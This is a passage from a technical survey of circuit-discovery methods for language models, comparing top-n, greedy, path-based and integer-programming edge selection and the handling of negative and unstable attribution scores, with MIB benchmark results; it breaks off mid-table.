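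Splitting the nodes makes the graph much larger. For their IOI prompts, GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges on average, roughly 18 times as many as before the split, and Llama-3 8B has almost 26 million. Connecting the circuit also becomes harder. In the IOI prompt, a head that detects the repeated name works at the second "John", but the model produces its answer at the last word, "to". The head's output can affect the answer only if attention edges carry it to that last position.

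Haklay and colleagues address this with a version of the greedy search that starts only from the output at the last token, so a node at any other token can join only if attention edges connect it to that token. When the budget runs out, they remove every node that has no path from an input embedding.

Prompts of different lengths need another step, because the fifth token of one prompt may be unrelated to the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled "subject". They add up the edge scores between each pair of spans, average the totals over the prompts, and run the greedy search on a graph with one position per span. One selected edge can then stand for several edges in a prompt, so circuit size varies between prompts, and they report the average size.

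They tested the method on the "greater-than" task, where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits from the ordinary graph but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. This supports splitting the graph by position, since an ordinary circuit has to keep an edge at every token even if the edge matters at only one. The comparison provides little evidence about greedy selection itself, because the graph and the scores also changed.

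### Information flow routes

Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita introduced another method that traces a circuit back from the output, called information flow routes, in 2024. It needs no corrupted sentence and no gradients. In the version that Mueller and colleagues adapted for MIB, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\text{imp}(u,v) = \frac{\max\left(\lVert a_v\rVert_1 - \lVert a_u - a_v\rVert_1,\; 0\right)}{\sum_{u'} \max\left(\lVert a_v\rVert_1 - \lVert a_{u'} - a_v\rVert_1,\; 0\right)}$$

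where $a_v$ is the input to $v$, $a_u$ is the output of $u$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The sum in the denominator covers all the nodes with an edge to $v$.

Suppose $v$ receives (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) from three nodes, so its input is (4, 2), with a size of 6. The first output differs from the input by 1, which leaves 6 − 1 = 5. The second differs by 4, which leaves 2. The third differs by 7, which is more than the input's size, so its value is set to zero. Dividing each value by their total, 7, gives scores of 0.71, 0.29 and 0.

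Top-n selection is almost useless with these scores because the scores into each node add up to 1. A first-layer head reads only from the input embeddings, so its query, key and value edges each get the highest possible score of 1. GPT-2 small has 36 such edges, and MIB's smallest circuit size for that model is 32 edges. Top-n selection could therefore fill the whole circuit with edges from the input to the first layer, and the clean-up would then delete them all.

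In a backward greedy search, those edges become candidates only after the head they lead into has joined the circuit. This prevents the worst cases but not all of them. An unimportant node may still join through an edge with a score of 0.1. If the main edge into that node has a score of 0.9, the search will add it before many edges that lead directly to the output.

The results were mostly poor. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues report a CMD of 0.42, about halfway between EAP and random scores. With Llama-3.1 8B the CMD was 0.83, which is worse than random (0.74). The method did better on arithmetic with the same model, where its CMD was 0.22 and its CPR of 0.89 was higher than EAP's 0.55. A likely cause of the poor results is that the scores don't involve the task, so they can't separate the edges that help choose between "Mary" and "John" from the edges that the model needs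 for any English sentence. A lack of connections to the output can't be the cause, because these circuits came from greedy search.

### The evidence on greedy and top-n selection

Hanna and colleagues found top-n circuits less faithful than greedy ones, but they give no figures for the top-n circuits, so the size of the advantage is unknown. They use greedy circuits in their faithfulness tests, but top-n selection without clean-up in their comparison with hand-made circuits, to match the earlier work of Syed and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues also give little detail about needing greedy selection only for information flow routes.

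These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the two rules are closely related. If both use the same scores and the same budget of $n$ edges, the greedy search runs backward from the output, and there are no ties, then the greedy circuit contains every edge that top-n selection still has after the clean-up. Each of those edges lies on a chain of selected edges leading to the output, and every edge in that chain is among the $n$ highest-scoring in the model. The greedy search can follow the same chain back from the output, and it adds those edges before any edge outside the top $n$.

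So after the clean-up, the greedy circuit contains every edge in the top-n circuit. The two rules differ only in that greedy selection picks more edges connected to the output in place of the loose edges that top-n selection picks. The resulting circuits are nearly identical when there are few loose edges, as is probably the case in large circuits, but the greedy circuit can be much larger when there are many.

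A larger circuit isn't always more faithful, since some of the extra edges may harm performance on the task. Greedy selection also has limits. Hanna and colleagues' greedy circuits for subject–verb agreement were empty at 100 and 200 edges, and top-n selection from the same EAP scores would have left nothing either.

It is unclear which rule produced some of the published baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, calls the alternative to Nikankin and colleagues' integer-programming method "the naive greedy solution". But under the competition's submission rules, if a team uploads a list of scores, the organisers select the highest-scoring components at each circuit size. A team that prefers greedy circuits has to build and upload nine of them, one for each size from 0.1% to 50%. Both statements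 could be true if Nikankin and colleagues compared their method with their own greedy circuits while the leaderboard used top-n.

Since both rules are fast, a researcher can also run both and keep the one that works better. MIB provides a validation set for such choices, separate from the test data. Choosing on the test data would make the winning rule look better than it is.

### Scoring a whole path

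Greedy selection still builds the circuit from edge scores, and an edge's score combines the effects of every path that runs through it. Corrupting the edge from MLP 0 to MLP 1 changes the output of MLP 1, and that change reaches every later component that reads from it, so the score doesn't show which of these paths mattered.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score complete paths from the input to the output instead. IPE stands for isolating path effects. For a path that runs through nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$, they calculate one change after another:

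$$\Delta m_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a)$$
$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$$
$$\Delta m_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta m_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

Here $f_a$ is the computation at node $a$, $x_a$ is its input on the clean sentence, and $x'_a$ is its input on the corrupted one. The change in each node's output goes only to the next node on the path, and everything else in the model keeps its clean value. The last change is added to the model's final running total, from which the model computes its logits.

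Suppose corruption lowers the output of $a$ from 2 to 0.5, a change of −1.5. Node $b$ leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its input falls from a clean value of 1 to −0.5, so its output falls from 1 to 0, and a change of −1 goes on to $c$. EAP would multiply the full −1.5 by a slope of 1, ignoring that $b$'s output stops falling once its input reaches zero.

There is also a version without a corrupted sentence, which removes the path's contribution by setting $\Delta m_a$ to $-f_a(x_a)$. In that version the score is the percentage change in the logit of the right answer. The version with a corrupted sentence uses a measure called the indirect effect:

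$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(t') - P(t')}{P(t')} + \frac{P(t) - P^*(t)}{P^*(t)}\right)$$

$P$ is a probability in the intact model, and $P^*$ is the same probability after corrupting the path. $t$ is the right answer, and $t'$ is the answer that goes with the corrupted sentence. A path scores highly if corrupting it makes $t$ less likely and $t'$ more likely.

Scoring a path requires recomputing only the nodes on it, without running the whole model again. According to Brunello and colleagues, the path patching that Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit by hand took four forward passes for each edge.

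### Searching without listing every path

There are far too many paths to score them all, even though scoring one takes little compute. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$ paths in total (about 95 quadrillion), compared with 32,491 edges.

Brunello and colleagues therefore build paths backward from the output, one node at a time. They start with each node's direct connection to the output and score it as a partial path. They drop the path if its score is below a threshold; otherwise, they extend it back to every node that could come before it and score each of the longer paths. A path is complete when it reaches the input embeddings. Dropping a partial path also removes every longer path that ends with it, which makes the search feasible.

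The search relies on a complete path having no more effect than the partial path it extends, which is not always true. For example, if one path through a node raises the logit of "Mary" by 5 and another lowers it by 5, corrupting the node's whole output may change nothing. The search would then drop the node and lose both paths, although each has a large effect by itself.

Searching forward would let the program reuse changes it has already calculated, but Brunello and colleagues found that it didn't work. A partial path that starts at the input can still reach the output in many ways, so measuring its effect requires running the rest of the model. They tried estimating the effect with gradients, but the estimates were poor in the early layers, where a forward search makes its first decisions. They also report that limited tests of two other strategies, extending the best path first and keeping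 only the best few paths at each length, gave similar results.

As the threshold falls, the numbers of nodes, edges and paths found grow exponentially, and so does the computing time. The search has to find more and more paths to reach each new edge, because most new paths run through edges it has already found. Brunello and colleagues say that scoring every edge this way would require a prohibitively low threshold, and that the current version doesn't suit much larger models.

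### What the path search finds

With a threshold of 0.0001 on the indirect effect, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit and 47.6% of its edges. These percentages go up whenever the circuit gets larger, so they don't measure how many unnecessary components the search also included.

The MIB results are more informative. Each cell gives CPR (higher is better) and then CMD (lower is better):

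| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPE with a corrupted sentence | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| IPE with removal | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Exact patching of edges | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Random scores | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |

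On GPT-2 small, IPE with a corrupted sentence does better than EAP-IG and about as well as exact patching. The removal version does much worse, which makes sense because MIB tests circuits with corrupted sentences. On Qwen-2.5, both versions do much worse than EAP-IG. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges, since Qwen-2.5 has more layers and therefore many more possible paths. Missing edges would hurt the MIB scores even more because those scores depend mostly on large circuits, and a search that has scored only a small share of the edges has little basis for choosing the rest.

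Scoring paths one at a time also has a weakness that edge scores share. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, work out what happens when two edges into the same node change together. For small changes $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by about

$$\Delta m_1^\top \, Q \, \Delta m_2$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the task metric with respect to the node's input. The difference vanishes if the metric responds to that input in a straight line, but otherwise the effect of one path can depend on what arrives along another. Adding up path scores therefore doesn't give the effect of a circuit made of those paths.

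The MIB results also don't test circuits built from whole paths. The benchmark takes edge scores or finished circuits, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths through it. In the eight-edge graph, where the routes share no edges, each edge would get the score of its route. If those scores matched the routes' totals, picking the top three edges would select the complete route through A and B, which has a total of 12.

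Paths in a transformer share most of their edges. The scores into a node still add up to the same total as the scores out of it, because every path that enters the node also leaves it. But one strong outgoing edge can have the same total score as hundreds of weak incoming ones. If a researcher keeps only the highest-scoring edges, the node can keep its outgoing edge and lose all its incoming ones.

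## Choosing all edges at once by integer programming

Greedy selection evaluates only the next edge, so it can use its edge budget on a route that it never completes. Nikankin and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole circuits. They write the choice as an integer linear program (ILP), in which a solver sets yes-or-no variables to maximize a linear total under linear constraints. The solution is the connected circuit with the highest total score within the edge budget.

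### The variables and constraints

Each edge $e$ has a variable $x_e$, which is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if it doesn't. Each node $v$ has a similar variable $y_v$. With $a(e)$ for the score of an edge, $k$ for the budget, $s$ for the input node and $t$ for the output node, the solver maximises

$$\sum_{e \in E} a(e)\, x_e$$

under these constraints:

| Constraint | Applies to | Meaning |
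|---|---|---|
| $\sum_{e} x_e \le k$ | the whole circuit | The circuit has at most $k$ edges. |
| $y_s = y_t = 1$ | input and output | The circuit includes both ends of the graph. |
| $x_e \le y_u$ and $x_e \le y_v$ | every edge $e$ from $u$ to $v$ | An edge brings both of its nodes with it. |
| $\sum_{e \text{ into } v} x_e \ge y_v$ | every node except the input | A node in the circuit has an incoming edge there. |
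| $\sum_{e \text{ out of } v} x_e \ge y_v$ | every node except the output | A node in the circuit has an outgoing edge there. |

The exceptions in the last two rows come from the paper's text. Its printed formulas apply to every node, which would leave the program with no solution because no edge leads into the input. Nikankin and colleagues also include an optional constraint, the positive-negative ratio, that sets a minimum number of edges with positive scores.

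For GPT-2 small, this comes to 32,491 edge variables, 158 node variables and about 65,000 constraints. The query, key and value edges between the same two heads each have their own variable.

### Why every selected edge lies on a complete route

Together, the constraints guarantee a path to the output from every intermediate node in the circuit, even though none of them is stated in terms of paths. Each intermediate node has an outgoing edge in the circuit, and the node at the far end of that edge must be in the circuit too. Unless that node is the output, it also has an outgoing edge, and so on. Because the graph has no cycles, a walk along these edges never returns to an earlier node, so it must eventually stop. It can stop only at the output, the one node that doesn't need an outgoing edge.

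A walk backward along incoming edges ends at the input for the same reason, so the two walks together form a complete route through the node. Every selected edge is also on such a route, because we can walk backward from its start and forward from its end.

The argument fails in a graph with cycles. If A fed into B and B fed into A, those two edges would satisfy each other's constraints without connecting to anything else.

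Clean-up pruning therefore has nothing to remove. The circuit also can't be empty, because the input must have an outgoing edge. If the budget is too small for even the shortest route, the program has no solution. This can't happen in a transformer like GPT-2 small, where the input embeddings have a direct edge to the output.

### The eight-edge graph again

In the invented graph from the earlier sections, the edge scores are 1, 5 and 6 on the route through A and B, 7 and 4 on the route through C, and 0.5, 8 and 0.5 on the route through D and E. D→E has the highest score, but the program can include it only by also including input→D and E→output. The program therefore has to choose among whole routes: three edges totaling 12, two edges totaling 11, and three edges totaling 9.

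With a budget of three edges, the best package is the route through A and B. A fourth edge changes nothing, because no two routes fit into four edges. With five, the routes through A and C fit exactly. The table gives the total score that each rule has left after clean-up pruning:

| Edge budget | Top-n | Greedy, backward | Greedy, forward | ILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
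| 5 | 11 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

The ILP can't do worse than the other rules on this measure, since it finds the highest total that any connected circuit can have. Its advantage would be much larger if D→E scored 80 instead of 8. With three edges, it would then choose the route containing D→E, for a total of 81, while neither greedy search would reach that route in five steps.

The best circuit for a small edge budget is not always contained in the best circuit for a larger one. With a budget of two edges, the program picks the route through C. With three, it drops both of those edges, and with five it includes them again. A researcher therefore has to solve the program again for each circuit size, whereas a single greedy run produces circuits of every size.

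### How the solver works

Nikankin and colleagues wrote the integer program with PuLP, a Python library for such problems, and solved it with CBC, an open-source solver. CBC uses branch and cut, which first lets the variables take fractional values because that version of the problem is fast to solve.

With a budget of four edges in the eight-edge graph, the fractional version takes the whole route through C and two thirds of the route through A and B, for a total of 11 + 8 = 19. A real circuit can't contain two thirds of a route, so 19 is only an upper bound on its total. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. The upper bound falls to 17.5 if the circuit must include the whole route through A and B, and to 17 if it must leave that route out. The solver keeps splitting and drops any case whose upper bound is no higher than the total of the best real circuit found so far. It also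 adds constraints, called "cuts", that rule out fractional solutions. In the end, only the circuit with a total of 12 is left.

In the worst case, each variable the solver splits on doubles the number of cases. Nikankin and colleagues found that the method scales poorly with the number of edges, and they ran it on only three of MIB's models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B. They left out Llama-3.1 8B, the arithmetic task and the harder set of ARC questions. They don't report solving times, so it is unclear how large a model the method could handle.

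### Results against greedy selection

On MIB's test data, Nikankin and colleagues report the ILP only in combination with their other techniques. Their validation results are more useful here because they include the ILP alone, with the same EAP-IG scores as the greedy baseline:

| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, ILP | CPR, greedy | CPR, ILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.0411 | **0.0370** | **2.930** | 2.915 |
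| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0254 | **0.0242** | **2.255** | 2.193 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | **0.0564** | 0.0646 | **5.441** | 5.349 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.1403 | **0.1348** | 1.242 | **1.384** |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | **0.1234** | 0.1253 | 1.822 | **1.824** |
| Gemma-2, ARC (easy) | **0.0417** | 0.0477 | **1.922** | 1.920 |

Compared with greedy selection, the ILP improved CMD (lower is better) in three of the six cases and worsened it in the other three. It improved CPR (higher is better) in two, one of them by only 0.002. Averaged over the six cases, the ILP is very slightly worse on both measures. All three cases with worse CMD involve Gemma-2, the largest of the models, but six cases without error bars are too few to conclude anything from that.

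The ILP may help small circuits more than these numbers show. If it raised faithfulness from 0.7 to 0.9 at every size up to 2% of the edges and changed nothing at larger sizes, CMD would fall by only about 0.007, compared with the improvement of 0.004 on GPT-2 small. Nikankin and colleagues say that the ILP combined with the positive-negative ratio helped smaller circuits most, but they don't give faithfulness at each size.

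Requiring the circuit to be connected may matter more than finding the best connected circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* replaced top-n selection with a greedy rule that keeps the circuit connected. On IOI, the area under the faithfulness curve rose by 0.81 with EAP-IG scores and by 0.48 with scores from EAP-GP, another attribution method. These areas use a logarithmic size axis, which gives small circuits far more weight than MIB does, so they aren't comparable with the CPR values in the table.

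### Higher totals without higher faithfulness

In early experiments, Nikankin and colleagues found that ILP circuits had much higher total scores than greedy circuits, as intended, but their faithfulness did not increase to match. They don't say how much higher the scores were.

They suspect that the scores are the cause, since EAP-IG only estimates each edge's effect, and suggest that more accurate scores could bring out the full benefit of the ILP. This is plausible, because adding up hundreds of estimates also adds up their errors. Hanna and colleagues similarly point out that the errors of EAP and EAP-IG look small for a single edge but accumulate over the graph.

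Exact optimisation can also make errors in the scores more harmful, because the circuit with the highest total tends to contain edges with overestimated scores. Suppose the true effect of A→B in the eight-edge graph were 2 instead of its score of 5. The true total would then be 9 for the route through A and B, and 11 for the route through C. With a budget of three edges, the ILP would still choose the route through A and B, while the forward greedy search would find the better circuit.

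But accurate scores might not be enough, because the effects of single edges don't simply add up. If they did, corrupting everything outside a circuit $C$ would lower the task metric $M$ by the sum of the scores outside it:

$$M(\text{model}) - M(C) = \sum_{e \notin C} a(e)$$

The model's scores have a fixed sum, so raising the total inside the circuit would lower the total outside it by the same amount. The ILP would then find the connected circuit with the best performance for its budget.

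Maximizing the total score fails even in a simple model. Suppose a linear model has only two separate routes, a three-edge route that adds 4 to the metric and a two-edge route that adds 5. Corrupting any edge removes its route's whole contribution, so exact patching gives each edge on the long route a score of 4 and each edge on the short route a score of 5. With a budget of three edges, the ILP picks the long route, because its total is 12 against 10. That circuit has a faithfulness of 4/9, or 0.44. Top-n selection and both greedy searches keep the short route, with a faithfulness of 0.56. The total counts a route's effect once for each of its edges, so it favours long routes.

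Backup components cause errors in the other direction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this for the name movers in GPT-2 small. Setting the outputs of the three main name movers to zero changed the average logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads took over. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For two components, they write the joint effect as

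$$\delta_{\{1,2\}} = \delta_1 + \delta_2 + I_{\{1,2\}}$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the model's logits after an ablation and $I_{\{1,2\}}$ is the interaction between the two components. A larger set has one term for each possible group within it. Eleven heads have 2,047 such terms, and only eleven of them are the effects of single heads. The ILP's objective has no interaction terms at all.

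Gong and colleagues also prove that better scores of the same kind can't always fix this. A backup that does nothing in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that never matters. Any score calculated from those three quantities is then the same for both components.

Another mismatch affects CMD if the ILP uses absolute scores for it, as MIB's ranking does. If effects added up, leaving out two edges with scores of 3 and −3 would not change the model's performance, while leaving out edges with scores of 2 and 1 would lower it by 3. The ILP would still leave out the second pair, because that loses only 3 points of absolute score instead of 6. This can't be the whole explanation, since the ILP also failed to improve CPR in most cases, and MIB keeps the signs of the scores for CPR.

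### Telling the explanations apart

A direct test would be to run greedy selection and the ILP on exact patching effects instead of estimates. If inaccurate scores are the main problem, the ILP's higher total scores should then come with higher faithfulness. If they don't, the problem is more likely to be summing the edges' individual effects to predict their combined effect.

This test is feasible on GPT-2 small. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports ablating each of the model's 32,491 edges, though with 200 examples per circuit instead of the 600 used for faster methods. It describes the same procedure as intractable on larger models with about a million edges. A check that needs less compute would corrupt every edge outside one finished circuit and compare the drop in the metric with the sum of those edges' exact effects.

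Hanna and colleagues came close to the direct test when they ran greedy selection on exact effects, but they didn't compare it with an ILP. Their results give some support to both explanations. Better scores clearly helped on IOI, where circuits based on exact effects quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8 while EAP-IG circuits levelled off at 0.6, both using the logit difference. On the greater-than task and on naming a capital's country, exact effects had no clear advantage.

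On a task where GPT-2 small names a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with at most 2,000 edges. The two circuits based on exact effects did worse, which can't be due to errors in estimating the effects. Hanna and colleagues caution that the EAP-IG circuit may have performed so well because it left out important heads that hurt the task.

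### How hard exact selection is

Hanna and colleagues describe the ideal circuit as the maximum-flow subgraph between the input and the output, and say that finding it is "likely NP-hard". They don't prove this, and the comparison is confusing because ordinary maximum flow has fast exact algorithms. In ordinary maximum flow, each edge's number is a capacity, and the goal is to find how much can pass from one end of the graph to the other, with no penalty for using more edges. If the scores in the eight-edge graph were capacities, the smallest capacity on each route would limit the flow to 1, 4 and 0.5, for a total of 5.5.

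In circuit selection, an edge's score is the reward for including it, and each edge uses up part of a budget. Without a budget or any negative scores, the problem is trivial because the best circuit is the whole graph. The budget makes the problem difficult because the amount needed to add an edge depends on which connecting edges are already in the circuit.

Finding a single path is still easy. He and colleagues build circuits from complete paths, using a fast algorithm that finds the highest-scoring path in a graph without cycles. The algorithm moves forward through the graph and records the best total at each node. In the eight-edge graph, that gives 6 at B, 7 at C and 8.5 at E, so the totals at the output are 12, 11 and 9. Choosing several paths together is harder because they can share edges, and a shared edge counts only once toward the circuit's size.

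The problem the ILP solves is NP-hard in general, even for graphs shaped like a transformer, as a short argument shows. Suppose a model has two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Some pairs of heads, one from each layer, have exactly one edge between them that scores 1, and every other edge in the model scores 0. The problem is then to decide whether a circuit of 120 edges can have a total score of 100.

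The circuit needs 100 scoring edges, which leaves 20 for connections to the input and output. Each first-layer head needs an edge from the input, and each second-layer head needs an edge to the output, so the circuit can have at most 20 heads. Twenty heads can have 100 scoring edges between them only if ten heads in the first layer all connect to the same ten in the second. Deciding whether a graph contains a fully connected block of a given size is NP-complete, and a fast method for the ILP would solve that problem too.

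NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for real scores than for scores constructed to make it hard. NP-hardness also doesn't determine how close a fast method can get to the best total.

### Searching for faithfulness directly

The ILP never runs the language model, so its optimal solution is only guaranteed to have the highest total score. One could instead search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard such searches are. Its theorems concern circuits of neurons in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), judged by their output, so they don't directly cover the ILP or the choice of edges between attention heads. They do apply to searches for neuron circuits inside a transformer's MLPs.

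Adolfi and colleagues prove that two of their problems are NP-complete, and that both remain hard when the network's depth is limited. The first is to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. The second is closer to the way researchers test language model circuits. It is to find a small set of neurons that produces the output for one input when those neurons keep their values from that input and all the others take their values from different inputs. If NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can guarantee finding the smallest circuit, or even one within a fixed number of neurons of it. The first problem becomes even harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input.

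A quasi-minimal circuit is easier to find. It works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, but many of its other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding one. The automated search of Conmy and colleagues removes a component whenever doing so changes the behaviour very little. Adolfi and colleagues think this search is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this is one reason it gives interesting results in some cases.

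*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares how many faithfulness tests such searches need. A binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 15 tests on the edges of GPT-2 small, since the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. Trying to remove each edge once takes 32,491 tests. Repeating this until no single edge can be removed may take about a billion, since the number of tests then grows with the square of the graph's size.

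Even that last procedure can miss a smaller circuit, as Hadad and colleagues show with a toy network. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and its correct output is $x_2$. One circuit has three nodes, one carrying $x_2$ and two carrying $x_1$. It combines their values with exclusive or, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one node breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a single node that gives the right answer.

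## Negative and unstable scores

Every score in the eight-edge graph was positive, so a higher score always meant a more useful edge. Real models also have edges that lower performance on the task, which have negative scores, and edges whose scores change sign between samples of the data. The researcher has to decide whether these edges belong in the circuit.

### Signed or absolute scores

The negative name movers in the IOI circuit show what is at stake. Syed and colleagues grouped the IOI edges by the role of the head they start from. Edges from the name movers mostly helped the model, and edges from the negative name movers mostly hurt it. Edges from several other classes, including the heads that detect the repeated name, had scores centred on zero. (Their signs are the reverse of the ones used here, because they score the change in the logit difference instead of the change in the loss.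 A researcher who mixes up the two conventions would select the most harmful edges first.)

Ranking edges by signed score puts the edges from the negative name movers to the output last, while ranking by absolute score puts them near the top.

Hanna and colleagues rank by the absolute value of the scores. They acknowledge that ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs better, but it would also drop components that matter because they hurt performance. For IOI, a signed ranking would keep the heads that copy "Mary" to the output but drop the heads that suppress it.

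Whether to rank by signed score depends on what the circuit is for. Arad and colleagues suggest that CPR is more useful for finding components that help the model do a task well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. MIB accordingly ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by magnitude for CMD. A method's two results on MIB therefore usually come from two different series of circuits, even though both series are built from the same scores.

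Magnitude ranking can go badly wrong in small circuits. Suppose a researcher has just six edges to choose from, with scores of +5, −4.8, −4.5, +3, −2.9 and +2, and a budget of four edges. Magnitude ranking keeps +5, −4.8, −4.5 and +3. If the effects of edges simply added up, this circuit would have a total effect of −1.3, which is worse than corrupting every edge in the model. Signed ranking keeps +5, +3, +2 and −2.9, for a total of 7.1. (It takes −2.9 only because there are no positive edges left. A rule designed for CPR could stop at three edges.)

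*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* reports negative faithfulness for several circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges. At 128 edges, faithfulness was 0.13 for a standard model and −0.09 for an adversarially trained one. The paper suggests that ranking edges by magnitude lets in some with negative effects, but leaves testing signed ranking to future work. The suggestion is plausible because an empty circuit has a faithfulness of exactly zero, so missing edges alone can't explain a negative score.

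Sometimes the sign is lost before selection begins. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits behind the concept of animacy, merges all the edges between the same two components into one group and scores the group by the sum of its edges' absolute scores. A group with edges of +3 and −3 then scores 6, the same as a group with two edges of +3, so the groups can no longer be ranked by signed score. Adding the signed scores instead would give the first group a score of zero and exclude it, even if both of its edges matter.

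### A minimum share of positive edges

Nikankin and colleagues think that magnitude ranking selects too many negative edges for CMD as well, even though CMD is supposed to reward circuits that include them. Their remedy is the positive-negative ratio (PNR), a number between 0 and 1. With a budget of $k$ edges, selection has two phases:

1. Take the $\lceil \text{PNR} \cdot k \rceil$ edges with the highest positive scores, where the brackets mean rounding up.
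2. Fill the rest of the budget with the remaining edges that have the largest absolute scores, whatever their sign.

With a PNR of 0.75 and a budget of four, the first phase takes +5, +3 and +2, and the second takes −4.8. The three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Edges kept | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | +5, −4.8, −4.5, +3 | −1.3 |
| Signed | +5, +3, +2, −2.9 | 7.1 |
| PNR of 0.75 | +5, +3, +2, −4.8 | 5.2 |

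The total for PNR lies between the other two. Its circuit includes the most harmful edge, which signed ranking adds last, but its harmful edges don't outweigh the helpful ones.

If we ignore connections, PNR selects the same edges as magnitude ranking when that ranking already includes enough positive edges. A PNR of 0.5 would give the same four edges, because two of them are positive. When there are too few positive edges, PNR replaces the weakest selected negative edges with the next positive ones until it reaches the minimum. A ratio of 0 is therefore equivalent to magnitude ranking, and a ratio of 1 is equivalent to signed ranking until the positive edges run out.

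Nikankin and colleagues tested PNR with greedy selection on MIB's validation data. They tuned the ratio separately for each pairing of model and task:

| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, greedy with PNR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.0411 | **0.0221** |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0254 | **0.0217** |
| Gemma-2, IOI | **0.0564** | 0.0606 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | **0.1403** | 0.1484 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.1234 | **0.1058** |
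| Gemma-2, ARC (easy) | **0.0417** | 0.0548 |

PNR improved CMD in three of the six pairs, nearly halving it for GPT-2 small, but worsened it in the other three. This is odd because a low enough ratio should reproduce magnitude ranking, so tuning the ratio on this same data should do no worse than leaving PNR out. Perhaps the lowest ratio Nikankin and colleagues tried, 0.3, was still too high for some circuit sizes, or taking the positive edges first may change which edges the greedy search can reach. They don't explain how they combine the two phases with the requirement that each new edge attach to the circuit.

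### Filtering out edges with unstable scores

The sign of a score can also be unreliable. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the training data. Leaving out edges whose average score was practically zero, they counted those whose scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. The sign varied for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI (at most about 3,000 edges) and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on MCQA.

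Edges whose scores change sign between samples most likely have weak scores. If sampling error is roughly normal, an edge whose true score is one standard error above zero has about an 80% chance of getting a negative score at least once in ten samples. At three standard errors, the chance is only about 1%.

To remove unstable edges, Nikankin and colleagues use bootstrapping, a standard way of estimating how much a result depends on the particular examples in a dataset. From a dataset of $N$ examples, they draw $N$ examples at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They do this $\tau$ times and score every edge on each of the $\tau$ resampled datasets. For an edge $e$ whose scores have mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$, they compute the confidence interval

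$$\mu_e \pm z \cdot \frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. They keep a positive edge if the whole interval lies above a fixed threshold, and a negative edge if the whole interval lies below one. The mean $\mu_e$ becomes the edge's final score. They don't give the value of the threshold.

For example, an edge with a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 over ten resamples has an interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so it stays in the circuit if the threshold is zero.

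### Better CPR but worse CMD

The filter had very different effects on the two measures. These are validation results for greedy selection, with $\tau = 10$:

| Model and task | CPR, no filter | CPR, filter | CMD, no filter | CMD, filter | CMD, filter and PNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.930 | 3.187 | 0.0411 | 0.0965 | 0.0495 |
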